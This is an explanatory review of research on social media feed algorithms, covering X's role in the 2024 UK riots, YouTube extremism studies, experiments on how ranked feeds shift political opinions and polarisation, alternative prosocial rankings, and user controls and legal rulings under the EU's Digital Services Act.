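For these subjects, what an audit shows depends on what the account did before the harmful videos appeared. Searching for ways to starve oneself tests whether the app protects a child who is already in trouble, whereas lingering on fitness videos tests whether it leads a healthy child towards that trouble. If an auditor reports only how many minutes passed before the first harmful video, readers can't tell which was tested.

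### X and the 2024 riots

On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old murdered three girls in Southport, in north-west England. Posts on X and other platforms falsely claimed that he was a Muslim asylum seeker and gave him an invented name. Riots followed in several towns, and crowds attacked mosques and accommodation for asylum seekers. Amnesty International argued in *UK: Technical explainer on X's recommender system and the 2024 racist riots* (2025) that X's design had played a central role in spreading the material that fuelled the violence.

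Part of the argument rests on the ranking formula in the code that X published in March 2023. The formula favoured replies over likes, and a predicted reply that the post's author would answer counted 150 times as much as a predicted like. Amnesty found nothing in the formula that assessed whether a post was true or likely to cause harm, although X removed some rule-breaking posts separately. The formula therefore gave an inflammatory rumour an advantage if people were likely to argue about it.

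The formula gave the predicted chance of a report a weight of −369, so it could penalise a post before anyone had reported it. Amnesty therefore overstates one weakness when it says that the penalty depends on users reporting posts and so usually comes too late. It is unknown whether the model predicted reports well during the riots.

Amnesty bases the rest of its argument on view counts. Posts speculating that the attacker was a Muslim, a migrant or a refugee received an estimated 27 million impressions within 24 hours, and the invented name appeared in X's list of trending topics. Amnesty also examined 292 posts and reposts from 3 to 8 August by the far-right activist Tommy Robinson, who had about 900,000 followers. About 15% of them passed a million views. Over two weeks, his posts received more than 580 million views.

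The trending list is direct evidence that one of X's automated features spread the false name. The view counts show that the posts got many views, but not that ranking was the reason. Amnesty infers that it was because the posts had more views than the accounts had followers, but this can also happen in a chronological feed when accounts with large followings repost something. Elon Musk, who has more than 200 million followers, replied to Robinson during the riots. Amnesty acknowledges that reposting and heavier use of X in a crisis could have contributed to the view counts.

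The code was also 16 months old by the time of the riots, and Amnesty accepts that outsiders can't reconstruct how X ranked posts that week. X did not reply to questions Amnesty sent in July 2025. The communications regulator, Ofcom, concluded that social media posts appeared to have contributed to the disorder. Its finding concerns what people posted and read, and doesn't establish how much smaller the audience would have been under a different ranking.

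### Most viewers and the few who watch a lot

Evidence since 2019 suggests that YouTube's recommendations do not steadily pull most adult users towards extreme content. In a study by Chen and colleagues, 91% of participants visited the site but only 6% watched any videos from an extremist channel. Unsought encounters are rare for any one person, but they could still add up across a large audience. If 3% of YouTube's 250 million American users had one, that would be 7.5 million people. Most of them would have seen a video or two, which is very different from being radicalised.

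Just 0.6% of participants, equivalent to about seven people in a sample of this size, accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. These heavy viewers typically spent 16 hours a week on YouTube, compared with 12 minutes for the median participant. People who had expressed more hostility towards women in a 2018 survey watched more extremist videos in 2020. Their hostility may have led them to the videos, but videos they watched before the survey may also have encouraged it.

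YouTube's recommendations did little to interrupt this group's viewing. When someone was watching an extremist video, 41% of the recommendations beside it led to other extremist videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues may be right that these viewers would see more moderate videos if they let YouTube choose, but the viewers pick videos themselves.

Viewers would still have other ways to reach the same extremist channels if YouTube changed its recommendations. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* argues that extremism on YouTube depends on what creators supply and viewers demand, and that platforms' incentives shape both. YouTube hosts the channels, notifies their subscribers and can share advertising revenue with their owners, so a loyal audience of a few thousand may be enough to keep an extremist channel going even if the recommender never shows it to anyone new.

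## Do feed algorithms change political opinions?

People can watch an extreme video without agreeing with it, so researchers have also tested directly whether feeds change opinions. In randomised experiments on Facebook and Instagram in 2020, taking people off the ranked feed had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. In a 2023 experiment on X, taking people off the ranked feed also had no detectable effect, but people who were switched to it became more conservative on several issues.

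### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) report an experiment that ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, around the US presidential election. They moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed and left the others on the usual ranked one. Like Nyhan and colleagues' test of showing people less like-minded content, the experiment was part of a partnership with Meta, which owns both platforms. According to Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization*, the partnership recruited nearly 200,000 volunteers through invitations in their feeds.

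People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they saw fewer uvincivil posts and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. The researchers found no significant change in affective polarisation, polarisation on policy issues, or political knowledge.

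Some of these content changes might push people apart and others bring them together, so their effects could have cancelled out. A companion experiment with 23,000 Facebook users made a simpler change, removing all reshared posts from some people's feeds for three months. Princeton SPIA (2023) reports that these people saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, but their attitudes didn't detectably change either.

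These results don't rule out that social media has had a large effect on American politics over many years. Cunningham (2023) points out that the Meta experiments changed affective polarisation by less than 0.03 standard deviations, while national polarisation had grown by 1.1. An effect of 0.03 every three months would add up to 1.1 in about nine years if none of it faded. Some would surely fade, but a three-month experiment can't show how much. Cunningham concludes that the experiments were too small to test whether social media has contributed substantially to polarisation, but doubts, for other reasons, that it has.

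### Meta's emergency measures

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that Meta had changed the ranked feed while the experiment was running. Guess and colleagues had not mentioned the 63 temporary "break-glass" measures that the company introduced around the election on 3 November to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud.

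Bagchi and colleagues used a separate set of Facebook data and found that untrustworthy sites' share of news views fell by about 24% between election day and early March 2021. That period includes 51 of the experiment's 91 days. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% smaller in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Some of that difference may have come from the temporary measures.

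If the measures had cut the ranked feed's share of untrustworthy content by 24% throughout the experiment, then without them the share would have been about 22% below the chronological feed's, instead of 41%. This estimate is rough because Bagchi and colleagues used ratings of news sites, while Guess and colleagues counted posts by users with two or more reports against them. A surge of false claims after the election could also have hidden part of the measures' effect.

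The public knows little about what most of the measures did. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of them, based on a leaked memo that Jackson helped write for the congressional investigation into the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. For one measure, Facebook used software to give each post a confidence score for hate speech or incitement and reduced the post's distribution in proportion, so a score of 40% led to a 40% cut. Meta withdrew another measure, aimed at claims of voter fraud, on 30 November and this one in early December, both weeks before the experiment ended.

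The original researchers replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the ranking Facebook was using at the time, and that they had warned in their article that a different ranking might give different results. They stood by their conclusions, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much. Meta said it had been open about them. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, published later in the dispute, objects that none of the project's original publications explicitly mentioned the changes.

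The criticism seriously weakens the claim that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects people from misinformation. It matters less for the finding about attitudes, because nobody has shown that the ordinary ranking would have changed them. But the comparison group's feed contained less misinformation than usual for part of the experiment, so the researchers could have missed an effect of the ordinary ranking.

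Facebook has since changed again. Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, according to *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Guess and colleagues tested only what happens when people leave a ranked feed. In 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, so researchers could also test, without the company's help, what happens when people switch to a ranked feed. *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports the results.

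The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. Before the experiment, 76% of them used the ranked feed, which is X's default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them a few dollars to stay on it for about seven weeks, between July and September. 4,965 people completed the surveys before and after the experiment.

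The design contains two experiments, one among people who began on the chronological feed and one among people who began on the ranked feed. In each, the researchers could compare people who stayed on their original feed with people who switched to the other.

| | Chronological throughout | Joined ranked feed | Ranked throughout | Left ranked feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 626 | 580 | 1,918 | 1,841 |
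| Shares Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Considers investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Has a negative view of Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Uses X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |

The first opinion measure is an average score for how closely people's priorities matched issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. Joining the ranked feed raised this score by 4.7 percentage points. It also made people 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Leaving the ranked feed did not significantly change any of these measures.

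The researchers combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Joining the ranked feed moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.21, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. These are intention-to-treat effects, which compare people by the feed they were assigned, whether or not they used it. About 85% of people said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed, and correcting for those who hadn't changed the results very little.

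Leaving the ranked feed raised the index by an estimated 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. If leaving had undone the effect of joining, the index would have fallen by 0.12. A small sample can't explain the lack of an effect, because three times as many people began on the ranked feed as on the chronological one.

Neither joining nor leaving changed affective polarisation or which party people identified with, so someone could come to think less of Zelensky without changing party or feeling colder towards the other side. The shift in opinions seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved, but the sample was too small to test this difference reliably.

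### How the ranked feed could have a lasting effect

Some participants also installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. A language model labelled the posts by political leaning and account type.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | Difference after adjustment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% | +2.9 |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% | +1.0 |
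| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% | −15.5 |
| From conservative activists | 8.4% | 11.0% | +2.8 |
| From liberal activists | 12.9% | 16.1% | +3.1 |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% | +9.1 |

The ranked feed was more conservative than the chronological one, but it still contained almost twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones. This is partly because 46% of the participants were Democrats and 21% were Republicans. The largest political change was in posts from news outlets, which fell by more than half.

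The ranking boosted activists on both sides about equally, but people who joined the ranked feed became more likely to follow only the conservative ones. Among them, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Differences in exposure alone therefore can't explain the ranking's effect on whom people followed.

A new follow also changes the chronological feed. Suppose Ben joins the ranked feed and follows an activist he discovers there. If he then goes back to the chronological feed, he will still see all her posts. In the saved feeds, the researchers found that after seven weeks the share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points (60%) higher in the chronological feeds of people who had joined the ranked feed than in those of people who had never joined. People who left the ranked feed kept following much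 the same accounts as before.

Gauthier and colleagues think leaving the ranked feed had no effect partly because most people had used it before the study and had already followed the accounts it introduced to them. The opinion results fit this explanation, since people who joined the ranked feed ended up close to those who had used it throughout on all three political questions.

The main weakness is that people had chosen their original feed themselves. Those on the chronological feed were older, more likely to be white and to have a degree, and more likely to use X for serious news. The researchers got similar results after reweighting the groups to match on such characteristics, but could not match people on personality. Someone who bothers to turn off a ranked feed may react more strongly than others when it comes back.

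The researchers also did not move anyone onto the ranked feed and then off it again. They showed that the accounts people had started following would continue to affect a chronological feed, but not that the new opinions would last. The evidence that joining the ranked feed has any effect comes from only 1,206 people, and the evidence about feeds and follows comes from even smaller groups.

The experiment also took place about a year before Elon Musk endorsed Trump, and X has since replaced its ranking model. The conservative tilt was still there in November 2024, when Morosini and colleagues found that X's ranked feed amplified right-leaning posts by 23.3%, compared with about 20% for conservative posts in the 2023 experiment. More recently, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said the platform had cut ragebait recommendations by about 90%, according to IT之家. That wouldn't necessarily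 reduce the tilt, and nobody has repeated the experiment on the new system.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed only one kind of post, whereas a chronological feed changes many things at once. Their experiment took place on X during the summer of the 2024 US election campaign, and *Science* published it in 2025.

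The researchers used a browser extension to reorder each participant's ranked feed. A language model checked every political post for eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight. Such posts made up about a tenth of participants' feeds.

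The experiment lasted ten days, and the researchers left everyone's feed alone for the first three. For the next seven, they pushed hostile posts far down the feed for one group and added extra hostile posts from the participant's own political side for another. Each group had its own control group, whose feed order was unchanged. The 1,256 people who finished the study all identified as Democrats or Republicans, and politics made up at least 5% of their feeds.

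| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 degrees | −2.48 degrees |
| Warmth towards the other party, while using X | +3.24 degrees | −2.56 degrees |
| Anger while using X | −5.05 points | +5.13 points |

People rated their warmth towards the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 degrees, on which a change of about two degrees is small. The researchers compare it with about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties, and an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain considers a change of that size meaningful. The comparison is useful for judging the size of the change but not for extrapolating, because if each further week had the same effect, a year of hostile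 posts would increase hostility as much as more than 150 years of the long-term trend.

The estimates are also imprecise. The confidence interval for the group with fewer hostile posts runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, and the interval for the other group is similarly wide. It is therefore hard to interpret why a 23% increase in exposure had about as much effect as a 91% cut. Adding a hostile post may have a larger effect than removing one, or the true effects may differ more than the estimates do.

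The changes in anger and sadness showed up when people answered questions in their feeds, but not in the survey they took the day after the experiment ended, so they probably faded quickly. The change in warmth was still present in that survey, but the researchers did not find out how long it lasted.

Nearly three-quarters of participants reported that the extension did not affect their experience of X. This makes it less likely that participants guessed the study's purpose and gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

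The experiment shows that a ranking can make people feel colder or warmer towards the other party, but not that X's own ranking makes them colder than a chronological feed would. Milli and colleagues' survey of Twitter users suggests that it could, since tweets in the ranked feed expressed more hostility towards opponents. However, the seven-week experiment on X compared those two feeds directly and found no such change.

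### Why the results differ

Leaving a ranked feed didn't change people's political opinions on X, Facebook or Instagram. The effect on X appeared when people joined the ranked feed, so the direction of the switch seems to matter more than the platform. But nobody has tested joining a ranked feed on Facebook or Instagram, and differences between the platforms might still help explain the effect. X is more political, its ranked feed added posts from strangers, and Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the effects depend on the platform owner's preferences.

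The experiments also measured different outcomes. Party identity and dislike of the other side build up over many years, whereas people may have weaker views on a new criminal investigation or a foreign war. This could explain why joining X's ranked feed affected opinions on Trump and Ukraine but not affective polarisation. It can't explain why leaving the feed had no effect, because the researchers asked both groups the same questions.

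Piccardi and colleagues found that affective polarisation can change within days, but they cut hostile posts by 91%. Switching between X's two feeds changes the mix of posts much less selectively. The ranked feed showed people more posts from activists but also more entertainment, and any extra hostility may have been too small a share of the feed to affect how they felt about the other party.

The explanation that earlier exposure has lasting effects fits more of the evidence than either of these. If a ranked feed affects people mainly by introducing them to accounts that they then follow, leaving the feed would do little on any platform, whereas losing access to the platform would also cut them off from those accounts. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. In another, leaving it during the 2020 election seemed to reduce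 support for Trump, but the result missed the researchers' threshold for significance. These experiments give only limited support to this explanation, because people who leave Facebook also lose contact with friends, groups and advertisements, and have more time for other things.

The effect on affective polarisation seems to have depended more on what the researchers changed in the feed than on how long the change lasted. The shortest experiment found an effect in a week, while the three-month experiments found none. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which tested alternative rankings for six months in 2024, reduced affective polarisation by an average of only 0.03 standard deviations. All the experiments were short compared with the years that people spend on social media.

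Feeds could still have effects that build up over years, and researchers can look for them by surveying the same people repeatedly. Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, did this with two large groups of Americans, one during the 2020 election and one during the Covid-19 pandemic, and also tracked their online activity. Using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in their ability to tell true claims from false ones. But Garrett studied the use of whole platforms and belief in false claims, so a feed could still have changed people's priorities or their opinions of politicians.

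### Effects on what people post

All these experiments changed what some people read while leaving the rest of the platform as it was. Clementson (2026) argues in a commentary, *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, that they therefore miss a second effect, in which ranking gives some messages a larger audience, people who post learn which messages spread, and the supply of posts gradually changes for everybody.

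An experiment comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one might find little difference between them, even though ranking has increased the number of angry posts in both. Suppose a politician posts ten times a week, and five of the posts are angry. The ranked feed shows the angry ones to twice as many people, so the politician's staff start to write eight angry posts a week. A volunteer who follows the politician on a chronological feed will now see eight angry posts too.

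Milli and colleagues made the same criticism of the 2020 experiments, pointing out that the results don't include the effects of creators adapting to the ranking (what economists call "general equilibrium" effects). Munger, a political scientist, goes further and argues that the largest effect of social media, by far, is the feedback audiences give to the people who post. In Munger's view, looking for effects on individual users is a habit left over from the age of broadcasting, when audiences had little influence on what broadcasters made.

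The argument explains how small effects on individual readers could coexist with a large effect on politics, but so far it rests more on reasoning than on measurement. Marketers adjust their posts to X's published weights, or are at least advised to. Nobody has measured how much of the anger in political posts is due to ranking, and politicians had reasons to attack their opponents long before feeds existed. Ranking could also reduce hostility, because people who wanted an audience would have a reason to write fewer hostile posts if a platform ranked them lower.

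Readers can also affect each other. *Ranking for engagement*, by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, presents a mathematical model of a ranked feed. In the model, people's reactions to an item change how visible it is to later readers, and giving more weight to likes and reshares increases misinformation. An experiment that moves a few thousand people to another feed leaves nearly all of these reactions in place.

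*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a model to estimate what would happen if many people switched feeds at once. In the model, a chronological feed consistently made the debate as a whole less segregated, an effect that appeared only in analysis of the whole system. This is compatible with the finding that affective polarisation stayed the same on X, because people can encounter the other side more often without liking it any better. The result depends on how well the model predicts people's reactions to a feed they haven't used.

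## Which changes to feeds reduce these effects?

Moving people from a ranked feed to a chronological one has not detectably changed their political opinions. Other changes include giving users controls, letting them describe the feed they want, and ranking posts differently for everyone. A new ranking reaches more people than controls do, because controls help only those who find and use them.

### Buttons, topics and plain-language requests

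*"Levers of Control" Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media*, from the Annenberg School for Communication, describes doctoral student Cameron Moy's review of these controls. Moy identified nine types of control across the five platforms most popular with American teenagers (YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and Facebook), with wide variation between platforms. Moy also found little understanding of how the platforms label content or how much the controls change what people see.

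People seldom use one of the simplest controls, the "not interested" button. *With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni and colleagues, 2026) cites data from the Chinese video app Kuaishou in which users pressed it for about one in 50,000 videos. The paper also cites evidence that such buttons often fail, partly because people don't notice them and platforms don't make clear what the buttons do. Many users expect the button to show them fewer similar videos without penalising the video's creator.

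Newer controls let people be more specific. As Trattner describes, Instagram users can adjust topics across several feeds, and TikTok users can adjust topics and filter out keywords. On 13 October 2026, Meta announced Facebook controls that accept requests in users' own words. A language model interprets the request, and the recommendations can change within the same session.

However, Facebook combines these requests with the signals it already uses. If someone asks for no more videos about a disease and then watches one to the end, their request and their behaviour conflict, and they can't tell which will count for more. Trattner argues that an explicit removal should stay in force until the user changes it, although a softer "show less" could remain flexible. TikTok says its topic controls don't remove a subject entirely. Instagram also lets people reset their recommendations, but it then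 learns from their behaviour again, so the old feed may return if their habits stay the same.

Trattner wants auditors to test whether an excluded topic comes back too early and whether "show less" makes a topic rarer. They could do this with pairs of sock-puppet accounts that behave identically, except that only one excludes the topic or selects "show less".

### How a small group can misuse a feedback button

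A platform could take "not interested" more seriously by promising to limit how often people see unwanted items. De Toni and colleagues studied a recent design that does this, the risk-controlling recommender. One model ranks the videos, and another estimates the probability that the user would flag each one as unwanted. The system removes videos when that probability is too high and can replace them with videos the user has already watched without flagging.

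The platform sets the cut-off using past records. It chooses the most lenient cut-off λ that satisfies:

[Q/(Q + 1)] R(λ) + 1/(Q + 1) ≤ α

Here Q is the number of users in the records, R(λ) is the average share of unwanted items they would have seen with that cut-off, and α is the limit the platform has promised. The other terms add a safety margin, which shrinks as Q grows. With 999 users and a limit of 1%, for example, R(λ) can be at most about 0.9%.

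Everyone gets the same cut-off and ordinary users flag very little, so a few people can affect all feeds by flagging a lot of videos. Suppose everyone watches the same number of videos, 99% of users flag one video in 50,000, and the other 1% flag one in 100. The small group then produces about five-sixths of all flags. The platform would conclude that feeds contained too many unwanted videos and tighten the cut-off, which would also remove videos that people wanted.

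In tests on Kuaishou data, 40 coordinated users, about 1% of the total, reduced the quality of other users' recommendations by 20% in the worst case, while flagging at most 1% of the items they saw. The researchers measured quality with nDCG, a score that is higher when the items a user would like are near the top. The group could not suppress particular creators or topics by flagging them, because the software applies the cut-off regardless of who made a video or what it is about. Giving each user a separate cut-off reduced the damage.

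These tests simulated a proposed system, so the 20% figure doesn't describe today's "not interested" buttons. But the tests suggest that a platform should be careful about changing everyone's feed in response to a signal that few people send.

Users can also improve recommendations by coordinating. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) models users who deliberately engage with content that a recommender neglects. In its simulation, recommendations became significantly better for people with niche tastes, while overall accuracy hardly changed. De Toni and colleagues cite similar research on music, in which fans who controlled 0.01% of the training data made a little-known artist much more visible by reordering their playlists, a method that propagandists could presumably use too.

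### An audit of the controls

Article 27 of the DSA requires platforms to describe their recommenders' main parameters and list the options users have for changing them. In *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act*, Fabbri (2026) reports an audit of how three platforms had applied this rule, which he first published with Ludovico Boratto in 2025. Fabbri compared the platforms' official audit and risk reports with the controls in the phone apps.

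| | Instagram | TikTok | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals disclosed | 442 | 170 | 12 groups |
| Controls disclosed | 55 | 22 | Matched to the 12 groups |
| Official auditor | EY | KPMG | EY |
| Verdict on the controls | Pass | Fail | Pass |

Instagram and TikTok each disclosed about eight times as many signals as controls. Most of Instagram's 55 controls are ordinary actions such as following, muting, saving and hiding.

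KPMG took a stricter view than EY of what counts as an option. It required a control to change one of the recommender's main parameters and to involve more than ordinary use of the app. TikTok's content-blocking tools, non-personalised feed and general settings didn't qualify. EY accepted similar controls on Instagram and YouTube. Fabbri found only marginal differences between the three platforms' controls and attributed the different verdicts mainly to the auditors' interpretations.

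Few of the controls let people ask for more of something. Instagram users can choose to see more or less political content from strangers, but the relevant document omitted this option. YouTube users can choose topics, but only from a list that YouTube generates. TikTok users can refresh their feed, but they also lose the parts they liked.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a review of DSA audit reports, criticises auditors for overlooking how people experience these controls. EY had reported that Facebook's choice of recommender was "directly and easily accessible", but in October 2025 a Dutch court reached the opposite conclusion about much of Facebook and Instagram.

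### A feed without profiling

Article 38 of the DSA requires the largest platforms to offer, for each recommender, at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) describes how Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta over its implementation of this option. Users had trouble finding it, and Facebook and Instagram returned them to the profiled feed whenever they reopened the app or moved to another section.

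The District Court of Amsterdam ruled that Meta had breached Articles 27 and 38, reasoning that people who turn off profiling and then open another section have not asked for it to be turned back on. It ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach and to keep Dutch users' choices even after they close the app.

Bits of Freedom had asked for an urgent ruling because of the Dutch election on 29 October 2025. Meta said the changes would take at least six to twelve months, then made them in early January, about three months after the ruling but too late for the election. About 4% of users had to wait until at least mid-March. An appeals court upheld the ruling in March and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, and by late May Meta had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. The order covers only users in the Netherlands. If Meta wins, it could go back to giving them the same version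 as the rest of the EU.

Fabbri also asks whether people will use the option now that it lasts. On X, about a quarter of participants in the 2023 experiment already used the chronological feed. In earlier experiments, less personalised feeds reduced the time people spent on the platforms, but they also showed people more untrustworthy content on Facebook and Instagram and were less enjoyable on TikTok. An easily accessible option gives people more choice and may help those who want to use an app less, but there is little evidence that it would reduce political division.

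### Five new rankings

A platform could also keep a ranked feed but change which posts the ranking favours. Li and Gao tested their reply threshold only in a simulation, and Piccardi and colleagues reordered hostile posts on X for just a week. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer experiment comparing five new rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025.

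The researchers chose two of the five rankings themselves and selected the other three through a competition. They recruited Americans who used these sites on a computer and had them install a browser extension. Before displaying posts, the extension sent them to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts. The analysis covers 9,386 people, each randomly assigned to one of the five rankings or to a control group that saw the platforms' ordinary order.

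| Ranking | How it chose posts |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that software rated highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, but also moved down insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts, mostly with posts that contradicted stereotypes about the two parties |
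| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts about politics and social issues with ones likely to interest both Democrats and Republicans |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15% of the feed |

"Bridging" means favouring posts that appeal to people on both sides of a divide. Diverse Approval applied the idea most directly. A language model scored each post from 1 to 5 for how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Democrat would find it, and did the same for an average Republican. A post needed at least 3 from both, and the lower score determined its priority. A post with scores of 5 and 2 therefore failed, while one with two 3s passed despite its lower average. The researchers did not systematically check the model's estimates against people's real reactions.

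The two Uprank rankings instead ordered posts by how they were written. The version that also demoted toxic posts took each post's score for constructive qualities and subtracted half its toxicity score and half its score for rhetoric such as scapegoating. On average, posts moved about 30% of the length of the list, or 15 places in a list of 50.

Challenging Stereotypes selected surprising posts, such as a report that Texas was producing more solar energy than California, and posts in which a source the person usually agreed with took a different view from theirs. Add News drew a quarter of its posts from left-leaning outlets, a quarter from right-leaning ones and half from moderate ones, and selected stories similar to what the person already saw.

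The researchers had planned to combine the five rankings for their main analysis:

| Outcome | Average effect compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Affective polarisation | −0.027 SD |
| Gap in warmth between own party and the other | −1.5 degrees |
| Trust in other people, out of 100 | +1.7 points |
| Quality of experiences on the platforms | −0.038 SD |
| Active time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
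| Active time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Active time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |

The rankings had no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other party or support for political violence. They also did not change how much violence people thought the other side would support. Even people who received extra news did not know significantly more about it.

The effect on polarisation is small. A change of 0.027 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 51st percentile. Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5-degree change with two and a half years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. People became slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own. Both changes narrow the gap, but not everyone would count cooling towards one's own party as an improvement.

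All five estimates pointed towards less polarisation, but only two were individually significant: "Add News" (−0.044 standard deviations) and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" (−0.042). The experiment was too small to show that these two worked better than the others. But neither "Diverse Approval" nor "Uprank Bridging" had a significant effect, so the results give no reason to think that promoting agreement is enough by itself.

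Most of the decline in people's experience of the platforms came from Add News (−0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064). Participants reported whether they had learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, or seen something that upset them or seemed bad for the world. News about politics may be unpleasant to read, or the new posts may have displaced ones people valued. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reduced polarisation without significantly worsening people's experience, which makes it the most promising of the five for a larger trial.

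### Did the new rankings cost engagement?

Time spent fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit but rose by 19 on X, although the paper's full title promises less polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement". For someone who spends half an hour a day on Facebook, 22 seconds is about 1.2%. By comparison, TikTok considered a 0.01% rise in engagement worth reporting. The abstract claims only that such rankings need not conflict with a business based on engagement, and the result for X supports this. The researchers don't know why X differed. Diverse Approval was an exception and reduced time there.

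The extension measured time only on computers. If people found the new feed dull and switched to their phones, their total use might not have fallen, and if they enjoyed X more on their computers, they might have used it less on their phones. The extension also delayed every feed by a second or two, including the control group's, so both groups used a slightly slower site than usual.

Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, the analysis included the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week, and only 3,739 completed the last survey. People with new rankings were no more likely to stop answering surveys than people in the control group, so drop-out probably didn't create the difference between the groups. But people willing to keep a research extension for months may react differently from those who remove it within days. The sample was also unusual in that 62% were Democrats or leaned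 that way, and everyone had said that at least 30% of their social media use was on a computer.

The experiment lasted six months, but the final survey, in January, measured effects after people had had the new rankings for about three to four months. The two Uprank rankings began in early September. The others began in early October on X and Reddit, and on 21 October on Facebook.

Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted one of these rankings. The ranking would apply on phones, less polarised users might share less polarising posts, and politicians and journalists would have a reason to write more constructively. But they might also learn to write whatever ranks well. The researchers had to drop one measure, meant to detect nuance, because it mostly responded to comment length. On a real platform, people could have ranked higher by writing longer comments.

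### Feeds that users write

Some of the researchers now want to let people choose such rankings. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* describes GreenEarth, a project to build open-source software that would let people on Bluesky use or create prosocial feeds. Researchers at Princeton working on a system called Bonsai are also studying what happens when users control their own feeds, according to Princeton Engineering's *What happens when social media users take back control?* (2026).

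A feed that follows written instructions is easier to understand than one based on thousands of past reactions, because users can read and change the instructions. But if a language model applies the instructions, its output for a particular post may still be hard to explain.

Writing a good description also takes effort, and interviews by Popowski and colleagues suggest that people often need help with it. People's wishes can also change. Fabbri's thesis cites a study in which people could adjust how personalised their music playlists were, and some who began with a lot of personalisation later reduced it because they wanted more variety. In another study, many people said they wanted new and varied items but tended to choose familiar ones.

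People who write their own feeds may also remove posts from political opponents, as happened when Milli and colleagues built feeds from users' stated wishes. Letting users write their own feeds may therefore do more to reduce opacity and unwanted content than to bring opponents closer together.

### Legal requirements for the default feed

Trattner points out that better controls can't replace safe defaults for people who never open the settings. The European Commission has gone furthest for children, recommending in its 2025 guidelines that minors be able to reset their feeds completely and permanently, and that their feedback have swift and lasting effects. Platforms don't have to follow the guidelines, but the Commission uses them when it assesses whether a platform protects minors as the DSA requires.

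In July 2026 the Commission also issued preliminary findings against Meta over addictive design. It said the company had not adequately assessed how features such as highly personalised recommendations encourage compulsive use of Facebook and Instagram. The Commission is preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which may cover unfair personalisation.

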